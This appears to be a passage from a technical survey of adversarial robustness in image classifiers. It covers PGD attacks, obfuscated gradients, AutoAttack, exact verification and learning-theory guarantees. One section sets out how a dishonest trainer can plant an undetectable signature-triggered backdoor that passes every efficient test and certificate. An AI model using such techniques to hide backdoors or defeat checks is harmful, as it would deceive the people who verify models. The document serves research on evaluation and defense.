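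Frank also gives an equivalent condition, that the points where both labels are equally likely after the worst-case attack have total probability zero. Clean data can satisfy this condition even when the attacked data violate it, as happens with the Gaussians at $\varepsilon=1$. Two Gaussians with the same mean but different variances have a unique optimal classifier for every $\varepsilon$. Another distribution has a unique optimal classifier without an attacker, but not for any positive $\varepsilon$. In more than one dimension, there is no general method for finding all the optimal classifiers.

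### Do these failures matter on real data?

Consistency can fail only when there is ambiguity, which some kinds of data rule out. Meunier and colleagues prove that any loss that is calibrated without an attacker is adversarially consistent if zero adversarial risk is achievable. For linear classifiers, Bao and colleagues show that convex losses can be calibrated if the probability of each label stays away from $1/2$ (Massart's noise condition). But Awasthi and colleagues report earlier experiments with restricted sets of classifiers in which several calibrated losses failed without realizability.

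For image classifiers, inconsistency is probably not the main obstacle. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the CIFAR-10 images they examined were well separated. If the classes as a whole are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, a classifier with zero adversarial risk exists, and the lowest possible worst-case cross-entropy is zero. The most robust model in the AutoAttack comparison was 70.7% accurate, so its expected worst-case cross-entropy is at least about $0.293\times0.69\approx0.20$. This is well above that minimum, so inconsistency cannot explain the model's errors. Limits of optimization, model capacity or training data are more likely causes.

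This argument uses the simplest kind of surrogate risk bound, an inequality that bounds the excess error in terms of how far the surrogate loss is from its minimum. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) extends such bounds from ordinary to adversarial risk. For a network that stops short of the minimum, these bounds are more informative than consistency, which describes only what happens as the loss approaches its minimum.

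The attacker's mismatch has a more visible effect. The best checkpoint from PGD training has 45.9% accuracy under 40-step PGD and 43.6% under 10-step BETA. BETA uses more than twice as many gradient computations, so the 2.3-point difference may not come entirely from the choice of loss.

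## From projected-gradient attacks to every attack in the threat set

Accuracy under PGD measures a classifier's resistance to one attack, but the defender wants it to resist every perturbation in the threat set. Mądry and colleagues argue that a network trained to resist PGD will resist all first-order attacks, which are those that rely on gradients of the loss. Later tests found that this was roughly right for their own networks but badly wrong for some other defenses. Even where the claim holds, there may be perturbations that fool the network but that gradient-based attacks miss.

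### The case for PGD as the strongest first-order attack

PGD reaches similar losses from many random starting points. The argument is that any perturbations with a much higher loss must therefore be hard to find with gradients, so a network that resists PGD should resist other first-order attacks too.

To support the observation, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD 20 times on individual MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. In each run, the loss rose quickly and leveled off after a few iterations, and the final values were similar across runs. Their experiment with 100,000 random starts per image, described earlier, also produced no outliers. The loss dipped along the line between any two solutions, so the runs had found separate maxima.

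The rest of the argument is a conjecture. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated maxima with a much higher loss may exist. They compare their attacker, who is limited to gradients, to the attacker in cryptography, who is limited to polynomial computing time. They consider the gradient limit natural because most of machine learning relies on gradient methods.

Of two attacks that reach similar losses, one can still succeed where the other fails. On their MNIST network, accuracy under 40-step PGD was 93.2% with one start and 90.4% with 20. If the loss ends near the level where the prediction changes, a small difference in loss decides whether the attack succeeds.

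### What random starts can miss

If none of 100,000 random starts leads to a better maximum, then with 95% confidence at most about 0.003% of the threat set does. In high dimensions, a region that small by volume can still be wide. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. A region that spans 99% of the allowed range of each value fills only

$$0.99^{3072}\approx4\times10^{-14}$$

of the threat set, so 100,000 random starts would almost certainly miss it.

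Carlini, Katz and colleagues (*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, 2017) compared a gradient attack's perturbations with the smallest possible ones on an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units. For ten images and each of the nine wrong labels, they searched for the smallest perturbation that produces that label, using a program that can prove no smaller one exists. Where the program finished, the gradient attack came within 12% of the smallest $\ell_\infty$ perturbation on average, which they take as support for Mądry and colleagues.

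In many cases, however, the smallest perturbation was 30% or 40% smaller than the one the attack found. Taking random steps before the gradient search did not help much, but after a small step toward the smallest perturbation, the search reached it. Gradient search could therefore find these smaller perturbations, but only from starting points that random restarts rarely produce.

The same experiment gives unusually strong evidence that adversarial training works. In 35 cases, the program finished for both an ordinary network and one trained against PGD. The smallest successful perturbation averaged 0.039 for the ordinary network and 0.165 for the PGD-trained one, a fourfold increase. No future attack can lower these averages, but they cover only these 35 cases and a tiny network.

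### Gradients that mislead the attacker

Some defenses resist PGD because their gradients are useless to an attacker. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three causes. A defense may include a step with no useful derivative, add randomness that makes any single gradient unreliable, or run so many computations in sequence that gradients vanish or explode.

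Thermometer encoding is an example of the first. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the code unchanged, so the gradient with respect to the pixel is zero almost everywhere. Its designers attacked the codes with a variant of PGD, trained a network against that attack, and measured 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

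Athalye and colleagues showed that the training had made the network resist only a weak attack. They left the network's predictions unchanged but computed gradients as if the encoding were a smooth ramp. Accuracy fell to 30%, compared with 47% for the network of Mądry and colleagues, which has no encoding.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018 that were said to withstand attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on misleading gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two exceptions, and its claimed robustness held up.

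Misleading gradients often leave signs, of which Athalye and colleagues list five:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Attacks that don't use the network's gradients do better than attacks that do.
- Some examples survive even when the attacker has no limit on the perturbation.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger $\varepsilon$ does not increase the attack's success.

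Thermometer encoding showed the second sign, because perturbations copied from another network reduced its accuracy to 67%, compared with 80% under direct attack. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defense can pass all five checks and still have misleading gradients.

### From PGD to AutoAttack

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to make testing less dependent on the tester's choices. It runs four attacks and counts an example as an error if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One raises cross-entropy, and the other raises the score of a chosen wrong class relative to the correct one. It divides this difference by the spread among the top scores, so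 multiplying all the scores by a constant does not weaken the attack. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses no gradients.

The table gives accuracies for four of the networks they tested.

| Network | Originally reported | PGD on cross-entropy | PGD on score differences | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
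| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 89.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 88.6% | 88.5% |
| Zhang and Xu (2020), CIFAR-10 | 68.7% | 71.4% | 37.5% | 66.9% | 36.5% |
| Pang and others (2020), CIFAR-10 | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |

The original estimate for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was only 3 points too high, so their conjecture was nearly right in that case. On MNIST, the most effective attack uses no gradients, so resisting every first-order attack would not have been enough.

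The last two rows contradict the conjecture as a general rule. Changing the loss that PGD maximizes lowered accuracy from 71.4% to 37.5% on one network and from 89.5% to zero on the other, and both versions are first-order attacks. AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of the 49 deterministic networks in the study. The difference exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight.

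RobustBench, a public leaderboard, is based on AutoAttack. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it lists each defense's accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known estimate of that defense's accuracy. In 2024, Bartoldson and others reported 74% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon=8/255$, 30 percentage points more than Mądry and colleagues' network.

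These figures are still upper bounds on accuracy under the worst attack. Liang and colleagues added a different kind of solver to two self-adjusting PGD attacks, and the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network fell from 67.33% to 67.26%. The small drop is reassuring, but attacks that all rely on gradients may fail on the same examples.

### Comparing PGD with the exact answer

For small networks, an exact method can find every vulnerable example. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, express a ReLU network as a set of linear constraints with on-off switches. If a unit's input $x$ lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, its output $y$ satisfies

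$$y\ge x,\qquad y\ge0,\qquad y\le x-l(1-a),\qquad y\le ua,\qquad a\in\{0,1\}.$$

Setting $a=0$ forces $y=0$, and setting $a=1$ forces $y=x$. A solver then looks for an allowed input for which a wrong class scores highest. Given enough time, it finds one or proves none exists. Units whose sign is the same for every allowed input need no switch, which makes the search much faster.

The next table compares the error under PGD with the exact error on MNIST. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of vulnerable examples that PGD missed, excluding those the network misclassifies without an attack. Certified training minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case loss instead of the loss under an attack.

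| Training | $\varepsilon$ | Clean error | Error under PGD | Exact error | Missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| Certified | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| Certified | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| Certified | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

PGD was most likely to miss an adversarial example when the smallest successful perturbation was close to the limit $\varepsilon$. Tjeng and colleagues point out that training could make a vulnerable network look robust by pushing the nearest adversarial examples toward the edge of the threat set, where PGD has trouble finding them.

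Exact verification is harder for networks trained against PGD. For two networks with the same architecture, the solver needed 3.5 seconds per example after certified training and 136 seconds after PGD training, because more than four times as many units needed a switch. Some searches ran out of time, so Tjeng and colleagues could only show that the PGD-trained network's error was between 4.21% and 7.21%.

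They also verified a CIFAR-10 network with more than 100,000 units at $\varepsilon=8/255$, and the solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of examples. But the network's clean error was 73% and its adversarial error was about 77%. The certified training that made it easy to verify also made it far less accurate than Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network.

A proof about a network's equations may not cover the program that runs the network, because computers round numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes networks built to exploit this. One had a test accuracy of 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. State-of-the-art verifiers did not cover all the ways such networks can behave once deployed.

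### Why an exact attack is hard to compute

Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, a result that Carlini and colleagues credit to Katz and others. A short construction shows why, starting from the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause of a logical formula such as "(A or B) and (not A or C)". No known algorithm solves this problem efficiently in general.

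Give each variable an input $x_i$ that the attacker can move anywhere between 0 (false) and 1 (true), starting from $1/2$. In each clause, A counts as $x_A$ and "not A" as $1-x_A$. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can compute

$$f(x)=\sum_i\min(x_i,\,1-x_i)+\sum_{\text{clauses}}\max\big(0,\;1-\text{sum of the clause's terms}\big).$$

If an assignment satisfies the formula, $f=0$ at that point. If none does, $f$ is at least 1 everywhere. Let $d$ be the first sum, which is the total distance from $x$ to the nearest assignment. That assignment violates some clause. The clause's terms are all 0 at the assignment, so they add up to at most $d$ at $x$. The clause therefore contributes at least $1-d$ to $f$, which gives $f\ge d+(1-d)=1$.

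Suppose a classifier predicts $+1$ when $f>1/2$. With two or more variables, it predicts $+1$ at the starting point, and the attacker can change the prediction exactly when the formula has a solution. An efficient exact attack on every ReLU network would therefore solve every such logical problem efficiently. This is a worst-case result, so it is consistent with some trained networks being quick to verify.

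### Classifiers that pass every efficient test

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how a dishonest trainer can exploit computational hardness to hide a backdoor in any classifier. Anyone with a secret key can then slightly change any input to get whatever prediction they like. The backdoored classifier checks whether fine details of the input contain a valid digital signature, and changes its prediction if they do.

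Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody who lacks the key and can only query the original and altered classifiers can efficiently find even one input on which they differ. If the original is perfectly robust, every efficient query-based attack on the altered classifier will measure an adversarial error of zero, even though every input has an adversarial example.

Someone who can read the weights might notice the signature check. For two simple kinds of model, including a ReLU network with one hidden layer and random features, Goldwasser and colleagues construct a backdoor that stays hidden when someone inspects the weights and the training data. The trainer runs the standard algorithm on the given data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses.

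This also limits robustness certificates. Suppose an ideal training algorithm produces only robust classifiers but admits a backdoor of this kind. An efficient verifier that certified the honest classifiers would also falsely certify the altered ones, since it cannot tell them apart. An efficient verifier that never issues false certificates must therefore reject both. An exact verifier can avoid this limit, but it takes far longer to run.

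Goldwasser and colleagues do not construct such a backdoor for deep networks trained against PGD. A defender who trains the network with trustworthy random numbers also does not face this threat. But their result rules out any efficient test that works for every classifier regardless of who trained it.

### Repeated play against a finite list of attacks

A learner with more powerful tools than PGD can have guarantees against every attack in the threat set. Feige, Mansour and Schapire (2015) study a game in which the attacker can replace each input with one of $m$ corrupted versions. The learner has a subroutine that takes any weighted dataset and finds the classifier with the lowest weighted error on it.

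In each round, the attacker assigns probabilities to the corrupted versions of every training example, and the learner finds the best classifier for that mixture. The attacker then raises the probabilities of the versions that fooled it. Because these probabilities change gradually, the players avoid the cycles of alternating best responses. By a standard regret bound, a random choice among the classifiers from $T$ rounds has an adversarial error on the training data of at most

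$$v+\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{2T}},$$

where $v$ is the value of the game. With $m=1{,}000$, about 1,400 rounds bring the error within 0.05 of the best possible.

For a CIFAR-10 image and $\varepsilon=8/255$, each of the 3,072 pixel values can take up to 17 levels, so $m$ can be as large as $17^{3072}$. The bound requires about 1.7 million rounds, but no computer could store a probability for every perturbed version of the image.

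### Why the learner may have to leave its class

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) prove a guarantee that does not depend on $m$. If a class of classifiers has finite VC dimension, a learner can use finitely many examples to come close to the lowest adversarial risk in the class, for any threat set. However, the learned predictor may have to lie outside the class.

A simplified version of their construction has $3k$ possible inputs, all labeled $+1$, whose threat sets do not overlap. For each choice of $k$ inputs, the class contains one classifier that can be fooled on exactly those inputs. It errs only at a single perturbed point in each of their threat sets, and no other classifier gets those points wrong. The data come from $2k$ inputs on which some classifier is fully robust, and the learner sees half of them.

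A learner that must choose from the class can find a classifier that is robust on the $k$ inputs it has seen. That classifier is vulnerable on half of the $2k$ others, and the learner cannot tell which of these others occur in the data. Its adversarial risk therefore averages at least $1/4$, even though the class contains a perfectly robust classifier. A majority vote of any three classifiers in the class is robust everywhere, because no two of them ever err at the same point, but the vote itself is not in the class.

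Montasser and colleagues extend this idea to a class with a VC dimension of at most 1. A learner that must choose its predictor from this class cannot learn it robustly from any number of examples. This is one reason to train ensembles, though it does not show that neural networks need them.

"Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning" (2020) shows how to build a robust predictor using a learner that is not designed to resist attacks. The number of calls to this learner grows with the logarithm of the number of perturbations per example, and the paper proves that this growth is unavoidable.

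### Learning from a perfect attack

The 2021 paper by Montasser and colleagues does not require the learner to know the threat set. The learner can instead consult a perfect attack oracle, which takes a predictor and an example and either returns an allowed perturbation that fools the predictor or correctly reports that none exists. The simplest version of the method has a list of $N$ candidate classifiers, at least one of which is robust on all the training data:

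1. Predict by majority vote of the remaining candidates.
2. Submit the training examples to the oracle one after another.
3. If the oracle returns a perturbation that fools the vote, delete every candidate that gets this perturbed input wrong.
4. Stop once the oracle has found no attack on any training example against the current vote.

Each successful attack fools at least half of the remaining candidates, so step 3 at least halves the list. The robust candidate is never removed, so with $N=1{,}000$ the oracle can succeed at most nine times, and $n$ training examples require at most $10n$ calls.

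The guarantee extends to new examples because the final predictor, a vote, depends only on the nine or fewer training examples where an attack succeeded. Anyone could reconstruct it from those examples, in order, and it is robust on all the others too. With 10,000 training examples, counting the possible sequences shows that its adversarial risk is below 0.9% with 99% confidence.

For infinite classes, the Littlestone dimension replaces $\log_2N$. It is the largest number of mistakes that a sequence of examples can force on the best possible learner when some classifier in the class classifies every example correctly. It can be infinite even for simple classes, such as all the thresholds on a line, where an attacker with a wide enough threat set can always pick another point between the thresholds that remain.

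### What an imperfect attack costs

PGD is not a perfect oracle. Let $c$ be a network's clean error and $V$ the share of examples that it classifies correctly but that some allowed perturbation would fool. If the attack misses a share $q$ of these vulnerable examples, the measured and true errors are

$$c+(1-q)V\qquad\text{and}\qquad c+V,$$

so the measurement is too low by $qV$. For the certified MNIST network with $\varepsilon=0.4$, $V$ is about 23% and $q$ about 43%, which accounts for the difference of almost 10 points between the PGD error and the exact error.

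The same misses can make the learning method stop while vulnerable training examples remain. This would rarely happen if the attack missed at random. With $q=0.4$ and ten vulnerable examples, a full pass would miss all ten only about once in 10,000 times. But real misses are less random. Carlini and colleagues found that when a gradient attack did poorly on an image for one target label, it often did poorly for other labels too. If the attack always misses the same examples, more passes don't help, and the bound of 0.9% applies only to that attack's success on new data.

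The share $q$ can also rise during training, as it does in catastrophic overfitting. Suppose an attack at first fools 40% of examples and misses a tenth of the vulnerable ones, so $V$ is about 44%. After further training, the attack fools 30% of examples and misses four tenths of the vulnerable ones. The measured error has fallen by 10 points, but $V$ has risen to 50%. The defender has to check the final network, because a value of $q$ measured by an exact verifier before the further training would not show this rise.
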